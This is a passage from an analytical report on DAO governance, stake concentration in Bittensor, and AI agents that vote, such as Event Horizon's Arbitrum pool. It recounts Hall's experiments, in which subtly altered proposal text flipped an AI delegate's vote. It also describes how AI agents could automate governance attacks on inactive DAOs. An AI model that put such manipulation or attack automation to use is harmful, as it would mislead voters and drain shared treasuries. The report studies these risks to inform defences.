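Fabi and colleagues' data on real attacks show how one successful vote can make the next one easier. In all 15 attempts they found, the attackers first tried to change who controlled the DAO's contracts or how many votes future proposals needed, and only then targeted the treasury. Ten attempts succeeded, mostly in DAOs where few members were paying attention. The data don't test the model of trusted delegates, because the paper describes the attackers as delegates in one place and as outsiders in another.

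A group can also change the rules to protect power it would otherwise lose. Suppose a group with 55% of the votes passes a rule that any further rule change needs 75%. If its share later falls to 26%, it can still stop the other 74% from reversing the rule.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system in which AI agents can't change the rules that determine their own power. Agents vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their work. Only humans can change the quorum, the minimum stake or the way the system calculates agents' reputations. An agent with many votes therefore can't use them to improve its own reputation score.

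Human control of the rules protects against the agents but not against the people who hold that control. Ruan and Zhang assume that most of the agents' owners are reasonable. An owner with both a powerful agent and influence over the rules could still use one to strengthen the other.

### Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays people for AI work, and stake affects how it judges that work. Miners run AI models for tasks such as answering prompts, and validators score the results. The network calculates a median score weighted by the validators' stake and reduces the influence of scores that are too far from it. It pays miners according to the adjusted scores, and pays validators more when their scores agree with the weighted median. Large stakeholders therefore help decide what counts as good work while earning tokens that can increase their stake.

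*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analyzed 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, separate markets for different AI tasks, using data from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

On Bittensor, validators with more stake earned more, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between stake and rewards. Among miners, the correlation between quality scores and rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than performance.

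This correlation doesn't necessarily mean stake was becoming more concentrated. If rewards were exactly proportional to stake, the correlation would be 1, but everyone's share of stake would stay the same. Comparing the top 1%'s share of stake with its share of rewards is more informative. The table uses medians across subnets.

| Wallets | Top 1%'s share of stake | Top 1%'s share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
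| Validators | 66% | 69% |
| All wallets | 90% | 24% |

The validators' figures are nearly equal, so the largest validators would roughly keep their share. Across all wallets, the top 1% by stake had 90% of the existing tokens but received at most about 24% of the new ones. If everyone kept what they earned, the largest holders' share would fall. Stake was less concentrated in older and larger subnets, though this compares different subnets rather than following each one over time.

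The largest holders could still keep their share if miners sold their tokens to pay for hardware. The quality scores measure performance imperfectly because they depend on the validators' own judgments. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a company in the same field. Their data end just before an upgrade that changed how the network values subnets, so the pattern may be different now.

#### Who controls Bittensor's rules

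Large stakeholders have less say over Bittensor's rules than over its scores. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the network has no on-chain voting, and a group with three Opentensor Foundation keys controls upgrades. Bittensor's documentation describes a 12-seat senate for members with more than 2% of all stake, but Bittensor has since removed the senate.

In April 2026, Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, left Bittensor over a dispute about who controlled the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three keyholders. Dare also said that Steeves had suspended Covenant's rewards and sold tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of the announcement.

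Steeves denied suspending the rewards and said he had sold less than 1% of his holdings, according to crypto.jobs' *Bittensor Co-Founder Addresses Governance Concerns Following Covenant AI Departure* (2026). If Dare is right, controlling the keys mattered more than holding stake.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would let a larger group review the keyholders' decisions. The group would have 16 seats for the largest eligible stakeholders and 16 for the owners of the highest-priced subnets. A change the keyholders approved would take effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers voted against it. The system wasn't live when Bittensor updated the plan in August.

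With 32 reviewers, the 16 stakeholders would be one vote short of blocking a change on their own. But if one person qualified for both groups, that person would count only once, leaving 31 reviewers. The 16 stakeholders could then block any change, including one that reduced their rewards.

Steeves also announced that people would be able to gain ownership of a subnet by locking up tokens. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports a proposed takeover threshold of 10% "conviction," apparently a measure of locked tokens, for subnets more than a year old. In the system that Lui and Sun studied, a subnet's owner received 18% of its new tokens. If owners still receive a similar share, people could use their stake to gain ownership and then lock up the new tokens they receive.

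### Capability and resources

An AI agent that does better work can earn more money, which its owner can spend on better models or more computing power. The agent may then earn even more. In Bittensor, rewards are only weakly linked to quality, which would slow this loop. Elsewhere, the case for the loop is mainly theoretical.

Even a temporary lead in agent quality could have lasting effects. In the growth model, a group that starts with 10% of the tokens has about 30% after ten periods if its holdings grow 20% per period and everyone else's grow 5%. If everyone else then gets equally good agents, the group's share stays at about 30%.

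Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) discuss unequal access to AI agents in *Agentic Inequality*. Some people may have no agents, while others have better ones or can run more of them. Earlier technologies mostly helped people do their own work, but agents can pursue an owner's goals without the owner's involvement, and many can work at once. They can also compete with each other. If a landlord's agent negotiates with a tenant's, giving both sides better agents may not help the tenant.

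Agents could also make people more equal, as the paper acknowledges. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might get competent advice for the first time, while the landlord might gain little from having a slightly better agent. In a DAO, small holders who don't have time to read a proposal's code might pay an agent a few cents to do it. If many did, turnout would rise and large holders would cast a smaller share of the votes. The overall effect depends on how much more the best agents earn than cheap ones, and for how long.

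*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will push institutions to replace people with AI, and institutions will then have less reason to respond to what people want.

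People could keep their right to vote while losing much of the influence that makes voting effective, even if no AI system seeks power or suddenly takes over. Losing either economic or political power would also make the other harder to defend.

Something similar could happen in a DAO without any change to its voting rule. Suppose AI agents write its code, review its proposals and do all its paid work. Humans might still have most of the votes, but they would depend on the agents to explain the proposals and couldn't put pressure on the DAO by refusing to work.

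People might avoid this outcome by owning the AI systems. If agents pass their earnings on to human owners, people as a whole keep their wealth, and the main danger is inequality among people. But ownership depends on laws, and companies run largely by AI might gain enough influence to change those laws, which would repeat the rules loop on a much larger scale.

It is also unclear how much political influence depends on being economically useful. Retired people no longer work but often have considerable influence because they vote, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their experience may not show what would happen if AI replaced nearly all workers.

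## AI agents that already cast votes

An AI agent can vote without earning or buying tokens, because people can lend it their votes. Arbitrum's members lent votes to a project called Event Horizon, which eventually ran hundreds of AI agents.

### Event Horizon's borrowed votes

In September 2024, Arbitrum agreed to lend Event Horizon the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year. According to Arbitrum DAO's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool*, the aim was to bring in tens of thousands of small voters. The proposal's text on Tally argued that someone with $500 of ARB has no good reason to vote, since their votes are "a drop in the bucket." Event Horizon would let such people direct a much larger block of votes if they had a free, non-transferable pass and passed Gitcoin's identity check. A team that managed wallets for the DAO kept the tokens.

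Event Horizon copies each of a DAO's proposals onto its own ballot. Its users vote on the copy, and the winning side gets all of the pool's votes. If 15 people take part, eight of them can direct all 7 million of the pool's votes. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, delegates had the voting power of about 320 million ARB in March 2025, so the pool had roughly 2% of the delegated votes.

Event Horizon reported that it had expected a few thousand voters but averaged only 10 to 15 per proposal in the first six months. With so few real voters, the pool was also easy to capture, and someone used fake accounts to sway a vote in which about 30 accounts took part. Event Horizon thought the culprit was probably one of Arbitrum's own delegates, making trouble for fun.

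Event Horizon interviewed several dozen users and concluded that extra votes didn't make up for the time voting took. It therefore gave each user an AI agent, which they could set up in under two minutes by answering a few questions. The agent read the proposal and the forum discussion, voted, and recorded its reasons. Users could see in advance how it would vote and overrule it. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150.

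Event Horizon argued that its mission hadn't changed. In its view, 1,000 agents that matched their owners' wishes 95% of the time were better than ten people voting for themselves. But the 95% was an illustration, and Event Horizon had only rough ways to check how closely agents matched their owners' wishes. It planned to ask people about past votes and to treat continued use of an agent as a sign of satisfaction, which would count people who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied.

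To keep out fake accounts, Event Horizon blocked known VPN addresses (which hide a user's location), looked for clusters of agents set up from one place, and compared users' chats with their agents. It could freeze any group it found suspicious. These measures let Event Horizon decide whose agents could vote, and it acknowledged that they made the pool more centralized.

Event Horizon also promised that the pool would abstain on any contentious proposal where it was likely to be decisive. If it always kept this promise, its users would have no voting power, meaning no chance to decide the outcome. The pool could still help proposals reach quorum, because Arbitrum counts abstentions as well as votes in favor, according to the rules quoted in Event Horizon's *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*.

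### The cut to 100,000 votes

Event Horizon announced the change but didn't ask Arbitrum to vote on it. L2BEAT, a research group and Arbitrum delegate, had supported the original plan because it would bring in more people. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave members three options: accept the agents and leave the pool at 7 million ARB, accept them and cut it to 100,000 ARB, or end the program. By then, the pool was Arbitrum's 19th-largest delegate.

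L2BEAT liked the idea of AI agents but wanted the experiment to continue at a size that couldn't swing a vote. It also argued that a pool of 100,000 ARB would be a poor target for capture. Event Horizon supported the proposal.

Most of the delegates who commented objected to the process more than to AI. Some wanted to end the program, because they thought a project that had changed its purpose should have to apply again. In the discussion of L2BEAT's proposal, another delegate, SEEDGov, asked who was behind the agents. There were 187 agents, but only 18 people had voted in December.

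The best argument for leaving the pool alone was about quorum. Arbitrum was struggling to get enough votes for its most important proposals and planned to lower their quorum from 5% to 4.5% of eligible tokens. One delegate, who was mildly skeptical of AI voting, pointed out that losing 7 million reliable votes would undo at least a quarter of the benefit of lowering the quorum. He preferred to keep the pool for that reason alone.

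The agents voted on the proposal too. Of 218 votes, 189 were for the cut to 100,000, 25 for no change and three for ending the program, with one abstention. The agents read the forum, where Event Horizon's own team had already backed the proposal, so the result may not show that they were willing to give up power.

Arbitrum's members also chose the cut. The team holding the tokens then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update on the result.

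### What happened when the year ended

The loan ended between April and June 2026, when the last 100,000 ARB went back to the treasury, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026). The foundation's records show that Event Horizon still had the votes of 100,000 ARB at the end of December 2025, and the foundation reported the same amount on March 31, 2026. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* says that Arbitrum declined to renew the loan, but it incorrectly says the loan expired around September 2025.

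By then, the agents had already stopped voting.

| Period | Votes in Event Horizon's Arbitrum pool |
|---|---|
| First six months, average | 10–15 |
| First weeks with AI agents | 100–150 |
| Vote on the cut, mid-2025 | 218 |
| September 25–October 1, 2025 | 381 |
| November 27–December 3, 2025 | 385 |
| February 5–11, 2026 | 1 |
| March 26–April 1, 2026 | 2 |
| April 2–8, 2026 | 0 |

The first three rows rely on Event Horizon's own reports. The other rows count individual ballots, starting with those on Event Horizon's *Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC’s ETH Treasury*. The two votes in March were on *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026). A week later, nobody voted on *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026).

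Event Horizon's reports on individual votes fit the early part of this pattern. They summarize the reasons of only eight or nine voters on some proposals, then count 96 votes on one proposal and 191 on a later one. The summarized reasons don't always explain the result. The pool opposed one plan for investing treasury funds, although at most two of the nine voters in the summary were against it. Either other people voted without giving a reason, or the summary is wrong.

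Event Horizon had said that once people set up agents, the agents would "continue to vote in perpetuity." It seems more likely that the service stopped running than that hundreds of users all lost interest between December and February. A shutdown would have stopped every agent from voting at once, whatever their owners wanted.

Event Horizon also listed Optimism, Uniswap, Compound, ZKsync, Gitcoin and ShapeShift as DAOs it supported, but it is unclear whether its agents still vote in any of them. On Uniswap's forum, Event Horizon claimed to have mobilized over $500 million of voting power across about 700 proposals. A total like this can count the same tokens once for every proposal. At the 50 cents per ARB that Event Horizon used in its halfway report, the Arbitrum pool was worth about $3.5 million, so counting it at every vote would produce a total of $500 million after 143 votes.

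Event Horizon had proposed a larger successor in *Agentic Governance Initiative* and formed a working group to develop it. Some delegates liked the idea of AI tools that would summarize discussions or help them draft comments. Others worried that outsiders could manipulate the agents, or that Arbitrum would come to depend on a single supplier.

### Predicting how a DAO will vote

Event Horizon never showed how well its agents voted. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Arbitrum, Lido and Uniswap. The AI ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. For each proposal, it received the text, the forum discussion, the results of similar proposals and the pattern of votes so far. It was instructed to choose the option that would most help the DAO's long-term growth.

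The AI's choice matched the actual result 92.5% of the time. The average human voter who had voted at least five times was on the winning side 76.6% of the time. Capponi and colleagues conclude that an AI could represent a DAO's voters well.

Most DAO proposals pass, though, so a rule that always votes yes would be a fairer comparison. The study doesn't report how such a rule would do, but its results by proposal type allow a rough estimate.

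| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters who matched the result | AI choices that matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The AI was almost never wrong on the proposals in the first row. The discussion and the running vote count don't explain this, because removing them lowered its overall score only from 92.5% to 91.7%. The most likely explanation is that nearly all of these proposals passed. If 99% did, always voting yes would be right on about 2,530 of the 2,553. Across all two-option proposals, that rule would score between 86% and 99%, depending on how many of the 398 in the second row it got right. The AI scored 94%, within this range, so the study doesn't show that reading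 the proposals helped.

Close votes are a better test. In 156 proposals, the winning option got no more than 60% of the votes, and the AI matched the result on 54% of them. Among the 118 with two options, it matched the result on 58%. With so few proposals, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the AI may have done no better than random guessing.

The AI's lead over humans also depends on how the human figure is averaged. The lead is 16 points if the average is taken over voters (76.6%), but only about four if the human figures in the table are averaged over proposals (88%). People also vote against winning proposals because they disagree with them, which doesn't make them bad voters. A delegate that matched every result would help a DAO reach quorum but would never change a decision.

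Capponi and colleagues also examined token prices in the three days around each result. Prices rose about half the time after the AI's preferred option won, and about as often after the DAOs' actual decisions. This gives no evidence that the AI chose better than the voters.

### AI advisers for shareholders

Investment funds vote on thousands of shareholder proposals a year and usually pay advisers to recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have over 90% of this market, and research suggests a recommendation from ISS can shift the vote by 20 percentage points. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ, which would help the bank vote $7 trillion of its clients' assets.

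The political scientist Andrew Hall built his own versions of such a system and describes them in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. His first was a personal delegate based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He worked with the model to write down his views on how companies should be run, then gave it a real proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI. The delegate recommended voting no, for the same reasons Hall would have given.

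He then altered the text of the proposal in a way that a human reader wouldn't notice. The request to Microsoft was the same, but the delegate now recommended voting yes. Hall notes that newer models often detect this kind of tampering and object to it, but sometimes miss it.

His second system imitated ISS. He gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructions based on ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them (at least 32), but small changes in wording noticeably changed this score. If Hall chose the best wording using the same 35 proposals, the system would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

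The ISS version was harder to manipulate than a model without such instructions. Hall still got it to reverse its position on a proposal to Disney, this time with a visible addition that he admits would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. We can't tell from two successful attacks how often an attack would work, but a dishonest proposer wouldn't need a high success rate. If a fund's AI runs on a publicly available model, the proposer can try many versions in private and submit one that works.

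Replacing ISS with an AI that copies ISS would also leave much of its influence in place. A fund could instead write its own principles for the AI to follow, but whoever wrote them would have a great deal of power. Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80% of the votes that investors hand over. Companies and activists would then study those systems and write their proposals to suit them.

Hall recommends using AI as one adviser among several. He also wants AI companies to warn users when small changes in a proposal's wording change the recommendation. A fund could test for this itself by having the AI judge several reworded versions and sending the proposal to a person if the answers differ. This would catch recommendations that depend on wording, but not a mistake that the AI repeats for every version.

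### The advantage of always voting

An AI delegate that votes on everything has an advantage over people even if its judgment is no better than theirs. Suppose the holders of 5% of a DAO's tokens normally vote. A bloc with slightly more than 5% that always votes can outvote them all, even though nearly 90% of the tokens belong to people who didn't vote.

The other voters rarely all agree, so the bloc usually needs far less. If the others cast a fraction t of all tokens, and a fraction q of their votes goes against the bloc, the bloc wins when its own share of the tokens is more than

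t × (2q − 1).

| How the other voters split (against the bloc–with it) | Tokens the bloc needs if the others cast 5% |
|---|---|
| 100–0 | 5% |
| 80–20 | 3% |
| 60–40 | 1% |
| 52–48 | 0.2% |

Event Horizon's pool was well below these levels. Its 7 million ARB were about 0.14% of the tokens eligible to vote, based on figures in Arbitrum's 2026 quorum proposal. If other members had cast 146 million votes, just enough for an ordinary quorum, the pool could have changed the result only if those votes split more evenly than about 52.4% to 47.6%. But by the same figures, holders had delegated only 349 million ARB in total, or about 7% of the eligible tokens, so a bloc with more than that could outvote all of the DAO's delegates combined.

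A company could assemble such a bloc without buying any tokens. For example, it might offer an AI delegate inside a popular wallet app and ask each user to approve it once. Event Horizon paid some token holders to delegate to its pool, and similar payments would speed this up.

People would probably vote more if a bloc kept winning against their wishes. Arbitrum's delegates rallied against blockful, a security company, when it rented votes for its own Security Council candidacy. But blockful had announced the purchase, and it concerned only one election. A bloc of agents could be just as active on routine proposals throughout the year, when few people are watching.

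### Personal agents for everyone

Personal agents could also make a DAO harder to dominate. If small holders' agents raised turnout from 5% to 25% of tokens, a hostile bloc would need more than 25% to defeat a united opposition. They would also represent people who now have no practical say.

Vitalik Buterin has argued for using AI to reduce the burden of voting. In The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), he observes that people who have to make decisions every week participate eagerly for a month and then lose interest. He wanted AI to support human judgment, not replace it completely. *Lessons Learned* credits him with a bolder proposal to have personal agents, trained on each person's preferences, vote automatically. An agent that handled routine proposals and asked its owner about important ones could satisfy both ideas.

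The blockchain NEAR planned to bring AI into its governance in stages, starting with assistants, then delegates, and eventually a chief executive. Its governance system, House of Stake, is now running. *Lessons Learned* dates the launch to late 2025, though the announcement it cites is from March 2026. NEAR funds the system by creating new tokens equal to 0.5% of the supply each year, so House of Stake doesn't have to keep asking for grants. This makes it more likely to last than x23.ai, a company that offered AI summaries and other tools for 29 DAOs and closed in September 2025. But *Lessons Learned* describes no votes by AI delegates at House of Stake, so the launch isn't yet evidence that they work.

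### Why personal agents might vote as one

Thousands of personal agents would spread power only if they followed their owners' different views. An owner's instructions can't cover every proposal, and when they don't, the agent votes the way its model tends to. Many agents would run on the same few models, so they would tend to vote alike on those proposals.

Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent on the same model, and 600 of them have never thought about a proposal that comes up for a vote. The model defaults to yes, so those 600 agents vote yes. The other 400 people have given their agents a clear view, and 300 of them are against. The proposal passes by 700 votes to 300, although people who had an opinion opposed it three to one. If more than half of the owners have given their agents no relevant instructions, the model's default wins however the rest vote. Someone who sets up an agent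 in two minutes has probably given it no instructions on most questions.

The agents can also make the same mistakes. Event Horizon's 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would work well if their errors were independent. If 600 owners wanted yes and 400 wanted no, an average of 570 agents from the first group and 20 from the second would vote yes, so the 590 to 410 result would still be right. But the agents would also be 95% accurate if they all understood 19 proposals correctly and all misread the twentieth. On that one, they would vote 600 to 400 for the side most owners opposed.

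An attacker would try to cause this kind of shared mistake. Someone who wants to mislead 1,000 human voters has to persuade most of them separately. If those voters all use agents that run on the same model, an altered text that fools one agent may fool most of the others.

Event Horizon's agents disagreed with each other. In September 2025 they split 317 to 64 on moving treasury funds, so 83% were on the winning side, close to the 84% average that Cong and colleagues found for DAO votes in general. In Event Horizon's *AGV* (2025), a council election with six candidates, the leader got only 39.5% of the agents' votes. Personal settings therefore seem to have affected how the agents voted, although nobody has established how many separate people were behind them. Under the pool's winner-take-all rule, however, the 64 agents that voted no in September had no effect on the votes the pool cast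 in Arbitrum.

A DAO could avoid that part of the problem by counting each agent's vote separately. Lavi suggests letting people choose which sources their agent relies on, which would make agents less likely to be misled by the same false report. Hall wants AI companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks. Both proposals would help, but different models still make many of the same errors, and most people would probably keep the default settings.

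Some DAOs might prefer to limit the share of votes that AI agents can cast, but they would first have to identify the agents. On Arbitrum's ledger, Event Horizon's 385 voters appeared as a single delegate, and nothing about its votes showed whether people or programs had decided them.

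## Lock-ups, delays and quorums

A DAO that can't tell which of its voters are programs can still adopt safeguards that apply to everyone. Lock-ups and quorums make captured votes harder to use, and delays give members time to react. All three also burden honest voters. AI agents could help attackers or honest voters, because they can easily wait for months and can read every proposal.

### Locking tokens before a vote

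A lock-up keeps an attacker from selling before a harmful vote lowers the token's price. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 15 require one. In six of these, each locked token carries one vote, and holders who want their tokens back must give notice and wait, typically one or two weeks, during which they can't vote with those tokens. If the notice period is a week and proposals execute two days after passing, an attacker who gives notice as soon as voting closes can sell five days after the theft.

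In the other nine, votes also depend on how long a holder agrees to lock the tokens. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, give the formula that the exchange Curve uses:

votes = tokens × lock period ÷ longest possible lock period.

Curve allows locks of between one week and four years.

| Lock period | Votes from 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 |
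| 1 year | 250 |
| 16 weeks | 77 |
| 1 week | 4.8 |

Someone who locks tokens for a week needs 208 times as many as someone who locks for four years to get the same voting weight. That weight also shrinks as the lock nears its end, so holders must keep renewing the lock to keep their full weight.

Pahari and colleagues report that none of the 15 DAOs had suffered an attack by token purchase. This is encouraging, but even if one DAO in ten suffered such an attack, there would be a 21% chance that all 15 escaped. The study also included only active DAOs with large treasuries, so it would probably have missed any that an attack had emptied.

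A lock-up works best when the votes cost more than the attacker can steal. Suppose an attacker needs $1 million of tokens to take a $600,000 treasury, and the theft halves the token's price. An attacker who sells before the price falls makes nearly $600,000. If a lock-up prevents them from selling until after the fall, they lose $500,000 on the tokens and make only $100,000 overall. If the price fell by more than 60%, they would lose money.

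But attackers can't lose more on the tokens than they paid for them. In March 2026, someone bought about $1,800 of tokens in Moonwell, a lending DAO, and proposed taking control of contracts that held about $1.08 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). Locking those tokens forever would have reduced the attacker's potential profit by at most about $1,800.

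Lock-ups also fail if the attacker can change them, as the winners of the vote at Steem could.

Honest voters who lock their tokens can't sell them in an emergency, and many refuse to lock them. According to Pahari and colleagues' figures, the locked share of outstanding tokens ranged from about 1% in Rari to about half in Lyra. An attacker in Rari could match all other voters combined by locking about 1% of the tokens. The DAO may also control the contract that holds the locked tokens, so a successful attacker may be able to take them.

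An AI agent doesn't need its savings for rent or a medical bill, so it can accept a long lock more easily than most people can. Under Curve's formula, an agent that locks for four years gets four times as many votes per token as a person who can commit for only one year. The agent's owner still gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere, which is about 22% over four years at 5% a year.

### Who gets the locked votes

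Curve, Angle, Balancer and Frax all give a share of their income to people who lock tokens, and more to those who lock for longer. Many holders want the income without the wait, so they use an intermediary. Convex, the largest on Curve, takes their tokens and locks them permanently. In return, holders get a "wrapped" token that earns most of the income and can be sold at any time. Convex doesn't exchange wrapped tokens back for the originals, and wrapped tokens often sell at a large discount.

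The intermediary also gets the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex held 53% of the votes in Curve and 46% in Frax, StakeDAO held 57% in Angle, and Aura held 65% in Balancer. Convex's share in Curve had been 45% in March 2023, when Lloyd and colleagues' data end.

According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Convex Finance*, people who lock Convex's own token, CVX, for at least 16 weeks decide how Convex votes, rather than people who deposit Curve tokens with it. The people who direct most of Curve's votes can therefore do so by locking a different token for one-thirteenth of Curve's maximum lock-up period.

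These voters may care less about Curve's long-term future than Curve's designers intended. Lloyd and colleagues found that when CVX holders voted on which trading pools should get new Curve tokens, each pool's share of the votes had a 0.99 correlation with its share of the payments offered to voters. This doesn't prove the payments caused the votes, since some voters may have had money in the pools they supported.

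Intermediaries can also restrain a DAO's founders. In December 2025, Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, asked for a grant worth $6.2 million for the development company he runs. Members rejected it by 54.46% to 45.54%. The Defiant reports that addresses linked to Convex and another intermediary, Yearn, cast nearly 90% of the votes against. Without those votes, the grant would have had a large majority.

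The company later received a grant. When it asked for more money in 2026, it settled on the amount "after discussing the proposal with the biggest voters," according to its *Swiss Stake Mid-Term Review and Grant Extension Proposal*. It had begun negotiating with a few large voters before a public vote.

AI agents could remove one reason to use an intermediary. Holders pay Convex partly to renew their locks, and a personal agent could do this while leaving the votes with its owner. But the agent couldn't make locked tokens sellable, so holders who want to be able to sell would still use Convex.

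### When to count the tokens

Counting token balances from an earlier block stops flash-loan attacks like the one on Beanstalk, because the borrower never holds the tokens at the end of a block. But it can make other attacks less risky for the attacker, because someone who buys or borrows tokens before the balances are recorded can sell or return them afterward and still vote.

Recording balances soon after a proposal appears can also shut out defenders. In March 2024, ENS recorded them one block, or about 12 seconds, after a proposal appeared. An attacker could register a large holding and make a proposal before anyone else had time to register. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in six of their 26 DAOs, at least one holder had more tokens than all holders together had registered. Waiting a few days before recording balances would let the other holders register too.

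Attackers can also wait until just before voting closes, so that nobody has time to respond. Under Curve's *Governance Proposals*, a vote cast in the first three and a half days counts in full. After that, the weight of a new vote falls steadily, reaching zero at the end of the seventh day. A holder who votes with a day left has 29% of their usual weight.

The same rule weakens defenders who hear about an attack late. With three hours left, their votes count for less than 4% of their full weight, while an attacker who voted early keeps full weight. Lido avoids this by adding a second phase in which members can vote against a proposal, or switch from for to against, but can't add support.

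### Someone has to read the proposal

Delays help only if someone uses them to respond. The attack on Indexed Finance in November 2023 nearly succeeded because the DAO had become inactive. Its last vote had been in mid-2022, and the attacker's proposal had no title or description. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, the attacker needed only about $4,000 of tokens to reach quorum and take a treasury of about $90,000.

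Someone noticed the attack and allegedly demanded 40% of the proceeds to keep quiet. When the attacker refused, the blackmailer told Laurence Day, a former contributor to Indexed, who asked his 30,000 followers on X to vote against the proposal. It lost by about $90 worth of tokens. It had been within an hour of passing, according to The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts*.

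Day could appeal only to people whose tokens were already registered. The members also missed an easier defense, which was to cancel the proposal. Indexed let anyone do this if the proposal's author no longer had enough tokens to make one. Feichtinger and colleagues found that the attacker had sold enough tokens to fall below that minimum before voting ended.

On May 20, 2023, someone attacked Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, through a proposal its members had voted for. The proposal looked almost identical to one they had already approved, but it also contained a function that let the attacker delete its code. Once the proposal had passed, the attacker used this function to replace the code with harmful code.

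The new code gave the attacker more than a million fake votes, according to Fortune (2023). The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that the attacker also drained tokens that voters had locked. The token's price fell by more than 36%. The attacker then proposed giving up the captured votes, and Blockworks expected the plan to pass (*Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*).

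Tornado Cash's members needed to notice the deletion function in the proposal's code, and more time to read the description wouldn't have helped them do that. A DAO could also have its contract check, just before execution, that the code is still what members approved. The check would have to cover any other programs the code relies on, since an attacker could replace those instead.

Even a DAO that spots an attack may be unable to stop it. ENS has a two-day timelock, but in the *Security Council* proposal, alextnetto.eth explains that canceling a passed proposal required the same process as the attack. Voting took more than six days, so the attack would have executed before a vote to cancel it ended. An attacker with a majority could also have voted down the cancellation. As a temporary solution, ENS assigned 3.8 million votes to a contract that could only vote against proposals.

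Without a way to cancel, a timelock protects users who withdraw their money in time, but usually not the DAO's treasury.

#### AI on both sides of the wait

Attackers already use patience and automation. At Synthetify, another inactive DAO, an attacker posted spam proposals over two months to test whether anyone would respond. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in one more proposal and took about $230,000, according to Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed*. An AI agent could test hundreds of DAOs this way at once.

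The Moonwell attacker bought tokens, made the proposal and voted it past quorum in 11 minutes. DL News reports that the attacker bought the tokens using a program that also contained code to automate the attack. Voting was due to stay open for about three days, and by the third day most votes were against the proposal.

AI agents could help defenders even more, because many of these attacks succeed or come close only when nobody is paying attention. After the Tornado Cash attack, Ronghui Gu of the security company CertiK told Fortune that DAOs should have outside experts check their code, but that checking every proposal is slow and expensive. An agent could do a first check in minutes and would read the tenth spam proposal as carefully as the first.

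The agent would still make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of honest proposals, a DAO with one attack for every 500 honest proposals would get ten false alarms for each real attack, and members might start ignoring them. Hall's tests showed that altered text can also fool an AI reader, so a DAO would be safer if several different models read each proposal and a person checked the ones they flagged.

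Warnings are also useless if nobody can act on them. Agents with registered votes could vote against a suspicious proposal immediately, but their owners would have to give them that authority beforehand.

### What waiting costs

Delays can slow repairs, as Moonwell found a month before the attack. In February 2026, its members voted for a change that caused the platform to value a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Contributors noticed within four minutes and limited further activity, but according to The Defiant, correcting the price took a five-day vote and timelock. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt, though some of it may have arisen before anyone could have acted.

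Shorter votes cause other problems. In June 2022 the lending platform Solend gave itself emergency power to take over a large customer's account, then held a second vote to cancel that decision. Fortune (2022) reports that one wallet spent $700,000 on extra votes and cast 90% of the total. The second proposal also lengthened future votes to one day. A co-founder admitted this was still short but said the team had to act quickly.

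A delay of several days can also give less protection when voters are on holiday. Aave's development company put a disputed proposal to a vote on December 21, 2025, and critics accused it of trying to rush the decision through while people were away for Christmas. The proposal failed, with 3.5% in favor, 55% against and 41% abstaining, according to DL News. A less publicized proposal might have gone unnoticed. AI agents could watch for attacks during holidays, but they could also launch them.

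A DAO can reduce these drawbacks by allowing quick action only to limit damage. Moonwell's contributors could restrict activity at once but needed a vote to change how the platform set prices. This works for many emergencies, but someone still has to decide which actions are safe enough to take without a vote.

### High and low quorums

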